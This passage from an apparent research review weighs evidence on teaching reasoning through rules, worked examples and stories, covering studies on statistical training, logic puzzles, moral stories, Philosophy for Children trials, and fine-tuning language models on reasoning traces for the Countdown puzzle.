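The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3. One participant wrote that Keith's reasoning was poor if the old man was telling the truth. This answer scored 1 because it didn't mention sample size or chance. Another participant thought that each man had been lucky on a different machine, and that neither machine was likely to be better. This answer scored 2 because it mentioned luck but ignored the difference between Keith's few minutes of experience and the old man's several years. An answer that scored 3 pointed out that Keith was judging the machines "on only a handful of trials" while the old man had years of them. To test the scoring, four people scored the same 300 answers, and all four agreed on 86% of them. The main scorer did not know which training each participant had received.

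*Frequency* is the share of answers that scored 2 or 3, and *quality* is the share of those that scored 3. Their product is the share of all answers that were good statistical answers.

| Training | Frequency | Quality | Good answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Mention | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

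Quality rose along with frequency, so the share of good answers doubled between the untrained group and the group with both kinds of training.

Training on the rule and training on the examples worked about equally well, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Merely mentioning the law had no detectable effect, so it is unlikely that the trained groups were only guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear or only needed a reminder of something they already knew.

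Examples also helped people who had learned the rule. They raised frequency by 9.5 percentage points compared with a mention of the law, and by 8.6 points when added to the rule. If the two kinds of training had taught the same thing, the second figure should have been much smaller. But the group that received both also had the most teaching, and the researchers gave the other groups no filler to make up the difference. The improvement in quality from adding one kind of training to the other was also less certain than the improvement in frequency.

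### Whether the training transferred

The problems fell into three types. The first had an obvious source of chance, such as a slot machine or a lottery. The second dealt with measurable things, such as car repairs or exam results, and the third with personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college. Across all the groups in the first experiment, people reasoned statistically on 75% of the first type, 48% of the second and 33% of the third. The quality of their statistical answers varied much less, from 53% to 63%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in noticing that the law applied, since people who noticed could use it about as well on all three types.

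All three worked examples dealt with measurable things, yet people who studied them improved just as much on the other two types of problem. Fong and colleagues tested this more carefully in a second experiment, with 166 students at the University of Michigan. Three groups received the rule followed by examples, and each group's examples came from a different type of problem. In the control group, 53% of answers were statistical, compared with 72% after examples about obvious chance, 81% after examples about measurable things and 79% after examples about impressions. Quality rose from 47% in the control group to between 66% and 70% in the trained groups. No group did especially well on the type it had studied, and people who had studied examples about obvious chance did slightly worse on such problems than the other two trained groups.

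This supports the formalist view that people reason with general rules, but the researchers give two reasons for caution. First, each type of problem was very broad, so an example about car repairs might have taught people something about "measurable things" without giving them much extra help on a question about schools. Familiar material might have had more of an advantage in a narrower subject, such as sport. Second, people took the test immediately after the lesson, when the law was still fresh in their minds.

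The improvement is also uncertain evidence of a reasoning habit, because the test booklet told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, a similar hint made a large difference to whether people used the story about the general. The hint can't explain the whole improvement here, since the researchers had also encouraged the mention group to use the law. But the experiment didn't test whether trained participants would use the law without being told it was relevant, as they would need to if it were a habit.

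### False alarms and a faulty example

Teaching people about small samples could lead them to object to sample size even when a sample is large. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven problems that had large samples. In one, an economist studies several hundred people who inherited wealth, finds that nearly 92% have a job that could support them, and concludes that a guaranteed income would hardly affect how many people work. The sample is flawed because people with inherited wealth are unlike everyone else, but a participant who objects that it is too small has raised a false alarm.

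There were few false alarms. On three of the seven problems, fewer than 2% of answers contained one. On a fourth, about 10% did, spread evenly over the five groups. On the remaining three, the rate was about 16% in the trained groups and 10% in the untrained ones. One of these three problems involved a random sample of 4,000 tax returns. People who had studied the examples were less likely to call this sample too small than people who had learned only the rule. One of the examples had shown them a large sample that was sufficient evidence. This supports including some stories in which the character checks the evidence and finds it good enough, because the rule that larger samples are better doesn't specify how large is enough.

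However, that example contains a mistake. Kevin, a graduate student, finds that 68% of 110 baseball players improved after they married. A member of the baseball commissioner's staff objects that family responsibilities must make players worse. According to the analysis, the objection fails because no data support it, and the size of the sample shows that marriage is good for a player's performance. The law of large numbers doesn't support that conclusion. By the same formula as before, the typical error in a figure of 68% from a random sample of 110 is about 4 percentage points, so we can be fairly sure that most married players improved. But many players marry when they are young and still getting better. To learn whether marriage contributed to the improvement, Kevin would need to compare the married players with single players of the same age.

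The scoring has a related weakness. In one test problem, a school superintendent cites a study of 240 school systems to argue for a return to basic skills. A board member replies that the systems that changed their curriculum probably already had more energetic staff. Her objection is reasonable, but a participant who agreed with it without mentioning sample size, chance or variation would have scored 1. The scores therefore measure how often and how well people used one norm, and are a less reliable guide to whether people judged the evidence correctly overall.

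### What the two lessons contained

The "rule" and "examples" lessons had a lot in common. The rule group saw the law at work in the gumball demonstration, which is itself a kind of example. The examples group began with a definition of the law, then read an analysis of each problem that used the law by name to explain the case. Every trained group got both the rule and at least one example, so the near tie between these two groups doesn't show whether people can learn a norm from examples alone. It does suggest that a short statement of the law with three everyday applications teaches about as much as a longer explanation with the gumball demonstration.

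The examples also had characters and a little plot. In one, Susan, the artistic director of a ballet company, each year hires a few young dancers who were brilliant at their auditions. Most turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest, and Susan decides that success frightens them. The analysis then explains that an audition is a very small sample of a dancer's movements. A dancer who is brilliant for five minutes has often just had a good day, so we should expect a more ordinary performance later.

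Susan makes the mistake but never learns this, because an unnamed expert gives the reasoning after the story has ended. To turn the example into a reasoning story, an author would have to show Susan noticing the pattern herself, perhaps when she remembers that a dancer she rejected later succeeded elsewhere, and working out why auditions mislead her. The experiment doesn't show whether this version would teach more. The characters' situations may have made the problems easier to remember, or readers may have learned only from the expert's analysis.

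### Statistical reasoning outside the laboratory

In a third experiment, Fong and colleagues looked for the effects of longer training in less artificial conditions. They asked 203 people why a businesswoman who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. The statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample, and that an unusually good one is partly luck. Only about 5% of undergraduates who had never taken a statistics course gave a statistical answer, compared with 80% of scientists and other technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. In another version, a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and chooses his meal by dropping a pencil on it. This reminder of chance raised the figure for the untrained students to 50% but didn't make their statistical answers any better, so noticing that the norm applied was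 again a separate problem from using it well.

This comparison can't show that the statistics courses were responsible. The scientists probably also differed from the students in ability, and they had spent years in fields where people constantly argue about evidence.

The fourth experiment deals with much of this problem. The researchers telephoned men enrolled in an introductory statistics course, a randomly chosen half in the first week of term and the other half in the last. An interviewer said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and began with real opinion questions to make this believable. She then asked why the best new player in major league baseball usually does worse in his second year. Of the students called at the start of the course, 16% gave a statistical answer, such as that a player who wins the award has probably had an exceptional year. Of those called at the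 end, 37% did. On a question about why very high batting averages never last a whole season, the share giving a statistical answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the share of statistical answers that were good rose from 24% to 50%.

The survey is the paper's best evidence about a reasoning habit, because none of the 193 students voiced any suspicion about it, nobody had hinted that statistics was relevant, and the test looked nothing like the course. It is also evidence of fairly far transfer, from a lecture hall to a conversation at home about baseball. But the course presumably included rules, examples and homework, and the result doesn't show which of these helped. Without a group of similar students who hadn't taken the course, we also can't rule out that the students' other coursework that term contributed.

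Answers to two further questions in the survey did not improve. One asked whether a better squash player should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. The answer is five, because a longer contest is a larger sample of the players' ability. The other asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. The researchers had no explanation for either result. The squash question may have been too unlike anything in the course. On the marriage question, students who had learned to ask about comparison groups might have criticised the study for reasons unrelated to its size.

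### What people retain

The telephone survey showed that a term's teaching could influence a conversation at home, but it couldn't show how long the effect of a short lesson lasts. Fong and Nisbett studied this in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991). They taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one of two narrower subjects, sports or ability testing, then tested them on that subject or the other, immediately or two weeks later.

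In the immediate test, people did as well on the subject they hadn't studied as on the one they had, as in the earlier experiments. After two weeks, their performance had declined on the unfamiliar subject but not on the familiar one, although they still did better on the unfamiliar subject than people with no training. Some of the transfer in the original experiments seems to have depended on having the law fresh in mind, and a smaller part of it lasted.

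Fong and Nisbett also tested what people remembered. Their results suggested that the lasting improvement came from remembering the rule, and that the details of the examples mattered little. Mar and colleagues found that readers recall stories more easily than essays. If Fong and Nisbett are right, this is a reason to prefer stories only if readers also remember the reasoning in them.

Kosonen and Winne (1995), in *Effects of Teaching Statistical Laws on Reasoning About Everyday Problems*, extended this research to university, high school and middle school students. Training improved their reasoning about everyday problems too, which suggests that the method doesn't require an adult's experience or a university education. But Kosonen and Winne taught the same family of statistical principles as the earlier studies, and other norms of reasoning have proved harder to teach.

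### When a rule alone fails

Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver (1986) got a very different result with logic in *Pragmatic Versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*. They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the claim "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 4 would disprove the claim. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could disprove it.

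Teaching people the logic of "if" and giving them examples helped them with such problems, but either one alone did little. Students who completed an introductory course in logic hardly improved. With the law of large numbers, by contrast, 25 minutes of teaching was enough, and the rule and the examples each worked alone.

Cheng and colleagues explain the difference by what people already know. Nearly everyone has a rough version of the law of large numbers, so a lesson can build on it. Few people seem to have a general rule for "if" that matches the one in logic textbooks. On this account, they have rules for familiar kinds of situations instead, such as permissions and obligations. For example, people easily see that enforcing a minimum drinking age means checking what underage people are drinking and how old the people drinking alcohol are. When Cheng and colleagues taught people how to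 check whether somebody has met an obligation, those people did better on puzzles that they could understand as being about obligations.

Fong and colleagues mention a similar limit to their own results. They chose problems that some untrained people answer statistically, and avoided the famous ones that almost everybody gets wrong. Even on problems about personal impressions, slightly more than 20% of untrained people's answers were statistical. Their results are therefore good evidence that short lessons can strengthen a norm people already partly know, but much weaker evidence that such lessons can introduce a new one.

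Stories may share this limit. If a story mainly works by reminding readers of something they already accept, it should promote the norm about samples well but teach the logic of "if" poorly. But a story can also put an abstract norm into a situation readers understand, such as a barman checking ages, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this might help when a formal rule doesn't.

### Rules and representations

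A teacher can also keep the same norm but change how people write the problem down. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) tested this in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, and people often get it wrong by ignoring how common the thing in question is.

Suppose that 1% of kettles have a faulty switch, and that a test gives a warning for 80% of faulty kettles and 10% of sound ones (invented numbers). The probability that a kettle with a warning is faulty is

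(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5%. Many people would guess something close to 80%. The problem is easier to understand when it uses whole numbers of kettles. Of 1,000 kettles, 10 are faulty, and 8 of these produce a warning. The other 990 are sound, and 99 of them produce a warning as well. So 107 kettles produce a warning and only 8 of those are faulty, which is again about 7.5%. Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies.

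Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer wrote a computer tutorial that taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to convert them into natural frequencies. Both versions led people through example problems, so the study did not compare rules with examples. The two groups applied what they had learned to new problems equally well, but people who learned to use frequencies improved more during the training and were less likely to lose that improvement over the following weeks.

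This result makes it harder to compare a story with a rule. Nadia thinks in natural frequencies, since she counts failed kettles, while a textbook would probably give failure rates as percentages. If readers learned more from her story than from the textbook, the reason might be her use of counts, in which case a teacher could get the same benefit by writing the textbook's numbers as counts.

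## Experiments on people with stories

Fong and colleagues' examples had characters, but an expert did the reasoning. Researchers who study stories have mostly asked whether people remember them, or whether children behave better and students work harder after reading them. Very few have measured how well people reason afterwards.

### Remembering a story

Mar and colleagues concluded from 150 comparisons in 37 articles that people understand and recall stories better than essays. The average advantage was *g* = 0.55, which would put the average story reader ahead of about 71% of essay readers. One article about a reading test supplied nearly 25,000 of the 33,000 participants, but leaving out any single study barely changed the average.

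A bigger problem is that most of the experiments compared a story about one thing with an essay about another. If people remember a story about a lost dog better than an essay about photosynthesis, the reason may be the topic rather than the format. Researchers tried to match the content in only eight studies. The average advantage of stories in those studies was almost the same, at 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so stories may have no advantage over essays with the same content. In one of the experiments in the analysis, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates about the circulatory system (*Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*). The students recalled 34% of the material from a story and 30% or 31% from expository text. Those who read the story did very slightly worse on comprehension.

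The least precise experiments on memory also tended to find the largest advantages for stories, which suggests that unfavourable results have gone unpublished. Mar and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished work and received two studies, in which people did better with the essay in all six comparisons. Only four studies in the whole analysis tested people after a delay, which is the test that matters most for a habit.

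Readers also draw more inferences from stories than from expository texts. *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, by Clinton, Taylor and colleagues, estimated an advantage of 0.36. This is less close to reasoning than it sounds, because the inferences concern the text itself. For example, readers can infer that a character will feel hurt if her friends don't invite her to a party because they already know how people feel about being left out.

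Readers can also remember or understand a text without adopting its norms. Many people can follow Macbeth's reasoning step by step without wanting to reason like him. A reader of Nadia's story has to see her as an example to follow, not just as someone fussy about kettles. The reader must then recognise that a nervous job interview is the same kind of problem. Most of Gick and Holyoak's readers failed at this step with the story of the general.

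### A story that made children more honest

Stories can affect what people do, at least for a few minutes. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child faced away from a table and guessed toys from their sounds, such as a duck from its quack. The experimenter then put down a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy, read the child a short picture book, and asked whether the child had looked.

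The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying. The others heard "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", or the legend in which young George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. Lee and colleagues expected all three to work, but only the George Washington story made a detectable difference. Among children who had peeked, those who heard it had about three times the control group's odds of confessing (the number of confessions per lie), with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.9 for the ratio. Lee and colleagues describe these children as three times less likely to lie, which confuses odds with probability. They also report that lying fell by about 18%, and they call the effect modest.

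Lee and colleagues suspected that the praise explained the result, so they read 60 more children a version in which George lies. His father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. These children did not differ detectably from the control group. This fits Bandura's theory that people are more likely to copy someone they have seen succeed.

The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The researchers compared each version with the control story but did not report comparing the two versions with each other. Besides reading the story, the experimenter asked children whether it was OK to tell lies, and then told them to be like George, or not to be like Pinocchio, and to tell the truth. According to the paper, the second experiment changed only the story. If so, the experimenter told those children to be like a boy who had just lied to his father, which may have confused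 them. We also do not know whether the original story would work without the instruction, or whether its effect would last until the next day.

This result is about conduct rather than reasoning, since a child who admits to peeking has not weighed any evidence. It is still useful to authors of reasoning stories, because three well-known tales with the same moral had different effects. Showing a careful thinker succeed might work better than showing a careless one fail, but always rewarding the careful thinker would bring back the problem that the author controls the ending.

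### Scientists who struggle

In *Even Einstein Struggled* (2016), Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues wanted students to see difficulty as a normal part of science. They gave 9th and 10th graders in four New York schools three stories of about 800 words each, on Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. Some students read about intellectual struggles, such as Faraday's failed experiments. Others read about hardships in the scientists' lives, such as Einstein's repeated changes of school as his father looked for work. A third group read only about achievements. The researchers compared the students' science grades in the six weeks before the readings with those in the six weeks after. They expressed each grade in standard deviations from the class average, and analysed the 402 students whose records were complete enough.

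| Stories about | Average grade before | Average grade after |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual struggles | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Struggles in life | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Achievements | 0.22 | 0.08 |

After allowing for earlier grades, both struggle groups did better than the achievement group, and the difference was largest among students who had been doing badly. But the struggle groups' grades rose by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The only clear change was a fall in the achievement group's grades, and Lin-Siegler and colleagues suggest that stories of effortless success may do harm.

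The grades can't show which explanation is right. All three groups were in the same classes, and the researchers measured each student against classmates. If stories of struggle led some students to work harder, the others' standing would fall even if their work was as good as before. A group in separate classes that read no stories would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, students who read about struggle were also no more likely than the others to say that effort matters or that people can become more intelligent. They did feel closer to the scientists. In interviews with half the students, those who had read about intellectual struggles felt connected to 1.9 of the three scientists on average, compared with 1.4 in the achievement group.

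The stories about failed experiments worked about as well as the ones about poverty and prejudice, but they should have worked better if students had picked up a way of thinking from them. This result is less surprising given how little thinking even the stories about failed experiments contain. One reports that Faraday went through "a number of trials and errors" before he built a device that worked, but doesn't show how he decided what to change after each failure. Each story also opened and closed by stating its main point, which was close to an explicit rule about persistence. Since every group read stories, the experiment compares different kinds of content and can't show what the story form adds.

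An earlier study, *How Learning About Scientists' Struggles Influences Students' Interest and Learning in Physics*, came closer to testing reasoning. Hong and Lin-Siegler randomly assigned 271 high school students in Taiwan to stories about scientists' struggles, stories about scientists' achievements, or extra physics teaching. Lin-Siegler and colleagues report that the struggle stories improved students' memory of the theory and their performance on more complex physics tasks, and that the extra teaching did not. The struggle stories did not teach the solutions, and the researchers attribute the benefit to motivation. Students who persist longer with hard problems may well solve more of them without having learned to reason differently.

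The effect on beliefs has varied. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Struggle Stories of Role Models Can Improve Students' Growth Mindsets*, gave 260 Chinese students five short stories about scientists in a single session. Undergraduates and graduate students who read about struggles came to believe more strongly that people can develop their intelligence, but high school students did not. Some students may have repeated what they had read, because the researchers asked about these beliefs straight after the reading and each struggle story ended by saying that the scientist succeeded through effort.

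Lin-Siegler and colleagues also mention a 1981 experiment by Zimmerman and Ringle that bears more directly on the difference between a demonstration and a story that shows the character's thoughts. Children persisted more with a difficult task after hearing someone who was persisting explain why than after only watching someone persist. The explanation was spoken, and the lesson was about effort, but the result supports the idea that learners get more from someone who thinks aloud.

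### Lipman's novels and the programme that followed

The best-known attempt to teach reasoning through fiction began around 1970 with Matthew Lipman, a philosopher in New Jersey. He wrote novels in which children work out principles of good thinking by talking to one another, and designed lessons where a class reads and discusses a passage. In the first novel, *Harry Stottlemeier's Discovery*, a teacher asks Harry what has a long tail and goes round the sun every 77 years. Harry hasn't been listening, but he remembers that all planets go round the sun and answers that it must be a planet. Afterwards he works out that a true sentence beginning with "all" can become false when you reverse it. He thinks this rule covers every sentence until his classmate Lisa gives him "No eagles are lions", which stays true when reversed, so he has to revise the rule.

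This is a reasoning story in the full sense, because the reader follows a mistake, a hypothesis, a counterexample and a change of mind, and can check every step. The mistake is also important, because people who turn over the 4 in Wason's card puzzle may be making it too, by reading "if A, then 4" as though it also meant "if 4, then A".

Lipman's programme, Philosophy for Children, has since spread to some 60 countries, and many schools now use it without the novels. In the English version, a teacher shows the class a story, poem, picture or short film. The children think of questions it raises, vote for one, and discuss it in a circle, giving reasons for what they say. The teacher asks for evidence and counterexamples, and tries to show that they are willing to give up an opinion when somebody has a good argument against it. The children therefore see good reasoning demonstrated mainly by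 the teacher, as in cognitive apprenticeship, and the stories serve to start the discussion.

### The two English trials

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials in English schools, has tested this version twice. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) evaluates the first trial, and *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the second.

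| | First trial (2015) | Second trial (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with the programme | 22 | 75 |
| Schools without it | 26 | 123 |
| Effect on reading | 0.12 | No evidence of an effect |
| Effect on maths | 0.10 | No evidence of an effect |
| Other measures | Writing (0.03), Cognitive Abilities Test (0.07) | Two survey questions on social skills, no evidence of an effect |

The first trial involved 3,159 pupils, but the reading and maths figures come from the 1,529 in the older year group. The foundation translated those two effects into about two months of extra progress. Schools Week's *EEF defends philosophy report* reports that critics objected that the evaluators had not tested whether the results were statistically significant. The foundation replied that evaluators use various approaches, and that it had rated the findings as only moderately secure.

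The objection matters here because the evaluators assigned whole schools, and pupils at one school share teachers and neighbourhoods. If the 1,529 pupils had been independent of one another, the standard error of the reading effect would have been about 0.05, and an effect of 0.12 would have been unlikely to arise by chance. But when Gorard and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation in scores would lie between schools. With about 32 pupils per school, that multiplies the variance by

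1 + (32 − 1) × 0.2 = 7.2

which raises the standard error to about 0.14, more than the effect itself. The correlation for pupils' progress may have been lower than for their scores. Even if it was only 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.10, and chance could easily account for the result.

There is a further problem with the size of the effect. The evaluators measured progress between two national tests, and the pupils in the programme had started behind. In reading they were 0.16 standard deviations below the other group on the first test and 0.04 below on the second. Some narrowing was likely anyway, because groups that score low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. The spread of the gains (0.90) implies that the two sets of reading scores had a correlation of about

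*r* = 1 − 0.90²/2 ≈ 0.6

so a gap of 0.16 would be expected to shrink to about 0.10 with no programme at all. By this rough calculation, about half of the apparent effect on reading would have appeared without any philosophy. The report's most striking figure was an effect of 0.29 on reading for pupils eligible for free school meals, who come from poorer families. In that group, the pupils in the programme had started 0.30 behind.

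The second trial made reading among these poorer pupils its main outcome and found no benefit for them or for other pupils. It was much larger, with 3,601 pupils according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), and the foundation gave it the highest rating for security. Its main weakness was that two years after the start, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level, and six of these had never run it. If those 35 schools got no benefit and the other 40 got the full 0.12, the average would be only about 0.06, which even a large trial could miss. But schools that adopt the programme in future will probably also struggle to fit it in, so the trial is a fair guide to what they can expect.

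Teachers reported benefits that did not show up in the tests. In the second trial, 96% of those using the programme thought their pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions, and 93% thought they had become better at expressing their own views. The pupils' ratings of themselves showed no improvement on two statements, one about how well they explain their ideas and one about working with people who disagree with them. Teachers who have spent two years on a programme are not neutral judges of it, but the foundation accepts that two questions may be too crude to detect such changes.

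Reading and maths scores are weak evidence of whether children reason better, and so are those two statements. The closest thing to a direct measure of reasoning in either trial was the first trial's Cognitive Abilities Test, a set of timed puzzles with words, numbers and shapes. The overall effect on this test was 0.07, and it came entirely from the older year group. Poorer pupils, who seemed to gain most in reading, gained nothing on it. If the programme had improved reading by improving reasoning, the same pupils should have gained on both. The puzzles also have set answers, so a child could learn to ask for evidence or admit a mistake without scoring any higher.

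### Studies that measured reasoning

Gorard and colleagues review earlier studies that tested reasoning more directly, and most of these had favourable results. In 1980, Lipman reported on 40 pupils in New Jersey. He taught half of them himself, twice a week for nine weeks, while the other half had social studies, and his group made significant gains in logical reasoning. In a 1993 English study that used Lipman's materials, 15 pupils had philosophy lessons and 17 had extra English. The philosophy group improved more in reasoning, which the evaluators assessed partly by judging video recordings themselves. These two studies come closest to testing the novels, but they are very small, and the people who ran them had a stake in the programme. One was Lipman himself, and the other later helped to develop the version that the foundation tested.

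Several studies used the New Jersey Test of Reasoning Skills, which was designed to measure what Lipman's lessons teach. They found larger effects than studies that tested literacy and numeracy. Gains on such a test can show that pupils learned the lessons, but they are weak evidence that the skills transfer to other tasks.

A study in Dundee avoided that problem by using the Cognitive Abilities Test. After 16 months of weekly discussion, pupils were 0.7 standard deviations ahead of a control group, and they kept their advantage two years later. But complete results were available for only 115 of the 177 pupils. The English trial, which had more than twenty times as many children, used a later edition of the test and found an effect a tenth as large.

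The Durham University thesis *An Evaluation of the ‘Philosophy for Children’ programme* (2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found a generally positive effect on reasoning skills. But its new study in 17 English primary schools, which tested critical thinking before and after a year of the programme, found no evidence of improvement, although pupils dropped out and the design had other limitations. The thesis still concludes that the programme is likely to help reasoning. That seems too generous, because many of the favourable studies were small and the people running them were often involved in the programme.

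Even a clear benefit from Lipman's lessons might have come from the discussion rather than the stories. Gorard and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Mercer and colleagues, in which 60 children in Milton Keynes learned ground rules for reasoning together over nine lessons, some of them at a computer. The lessons included no novels about children who reason, yet the children improved more than a control group on a test of non-verbal reasoning. To find out what Lipman's stories contribute, a researcher would have to give two classes the same discussions and only one of them the stories.

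### Fiction written to teach rationality

Some authors have written for adults with the same aim as Lipman. The best-known example is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published online between 2010 and 2015. In this version, Harry was raised by a scientist stepfather and treats magic as something to investigate. In an early chapter he gives Hermione another of Wason's puzzles. She has to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether they fit. Like most people, she tries only sets that agree with her guess and becomes confident of the wrong rule. The real rule is just that the numbers go up, and she could have found it by proposing a set she expected to fail.

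The passage teaches a specific norm, to look for evidence against your own theory, and it lets readers make the mistake themselves before Harry explains it. Harry also gets things wrong, as when he finds it absurd that a spell should depend on exact pronunciation, designs an experiment with Hermione to test this, and learns that it does.

The evidence that such fiction works comes mainly from readers' own accounts and from surveys of the online communities around it. Many readers say that the novel changed how they think or introduced them to the psychology of judgement. They may be right, but people who finish a 600,000-word book about the scientific method probably liked that way of thinking already. People also judge their own habits poorly. Somebody who has learned the phrase "confirmation bias" may notice the bias mostly in others. A survey can show that the book found an enthusiastic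 audience, and perhaps that it led people to study the subject further, but not whether they check their own theories more often than they would have without it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a story about reasoning with the same norm stated as a rule. Lipman's first chapter would be good material for such an experiment. One group could read about Harry and Lisa, another could read the rule that true "all" sentences may become false when reversed while true "no" sentences stay true, and a third could read the same examples worked through without characters. A few weeks later, everyone would judge arguments about unrelated subjects, with no hint that reversing sentences was relevant. Some of those arguments should be sound, to show whether people wrongly reject them.

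Fong and colleagues found that people did best with both a rule and examples, so a fourth group should get both the story and the rule. Logical rules are a promising subject for the experiment because Cheng and colleagues found that teaching such a rule alone did little. If a story can ever teach something that a plain statement can't, the difference should appear with these rules.

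## Experiments on models trained on worked solutions

Researchers can control what a language model reads much more precisely than what a person reads, so they have made some comparisons with models that nobody has made with people. Most of these experiments use reasoning traces for puzzles and mathematics problems. A trace that includes wrong turns, doubts and checks is close to a reasoning story without a setting or a named character, while one that goes straight to the answer is an ordinary worked example.

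### Four habits and a number puzzle

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each has about 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Both were bad at Countdown, a game in which the player combines several numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

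The researchers gave both models the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked. They looked for four, which the puzzle above can illustrate:

| Habit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result against what the problem asks for | "25 + 4 + 3 is 32, but that leaves out the 30." |
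| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another | "Adding the 25 makes everything too big, so I'll subtract it." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller ones | "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But the two families were also pretrained on different data, so this comparison couldn't show that the habits were responsible.

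The researchers therefore tried to give Llama the habits. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to solve Countdown puzzles using only certain habits, which produced five sets of traces: one with backtracking alone, three with backtracking and one other habit, and one with all four. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 traces from one set and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen had.

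To test whether Llama had simply needed room to write longer answers, the researchers trained one copy on empty traces and another on meaningless filler as long as the real traces. Both finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as Llama without any traces. Empty traces even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had. When Llama was trained only on traces that showed all four habits but ended in a wrong answer, it did just as well as with correct traces.

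It seems odd that wrong solutions should teach as well as right ones, but there is a simple explanation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes. Suppose that a share *x* of a model's answers include backtracking, and that these are correct with probability *s*₁ and the others with probability *s*₀. In the simplest version of the method, the strength of the push towards backtracking is

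*x*(1 − *x*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

If the model backtracks in one answer in a thousand, *x*(1 − *x*) is about 0.001. If it backtracks in one answer in five, *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.16, so the push is 160 times as strong. Fine-tuning on traces raises *x*, and traces with wrong answers can raise it as much as traces with right ones. Rewarding correct answers then strengthens whichever habits help, because those have the largest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₀.

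The models' later behaviour fits this explanation. After Llama had trained on all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. So the traces seem to have supplied a range of habits, and the reward selected among them. Selection can also make a habit harder to see. Qwen at first wrote out its checks, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one solution after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures.

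The traces and the test both used Countdown, so this part of the study shows only near transfer. It also gave no group an explicit rule, such as "compare every result with the target", so we can't tell whether Llama needed examples of the habits or would have learned them from a description.

### Adding the habits to web pages

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach the same habits with more varied material. They started with OpenWebMath, a large collection of web pages about mathematics, and used a model to search 200,000 of the pages for the four habits. Verification and backtracking were rare, as one would expect if authors usually publish only the solution that worked.

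The researchers selected one set of pages that showed the habits and another that showed few signs of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote every page in both sets as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. The researchers trained Llama on one set or the other before the usual reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen when trained on the habit-rich pages but improved only a little with the others.

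The training material was less similar to the test here, since the pages covered mathematics in general. The control group is also good, because it was trained on the same amount of mathematics in the same format. If it had succeeded, that would have suggested that any first-person rewriting helps.

But the two sets differed in more than the habits. Pages that show someone checking a result probably contain more worked problems than pages that don't, and may cover different topics. The researchers also told the rewriting model to include the habits in the first set and gave no such instruction for the second. Rewriting the same pages twice, once with the habits and once without, would have been a cleaner test.

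### Does imitation transfer?

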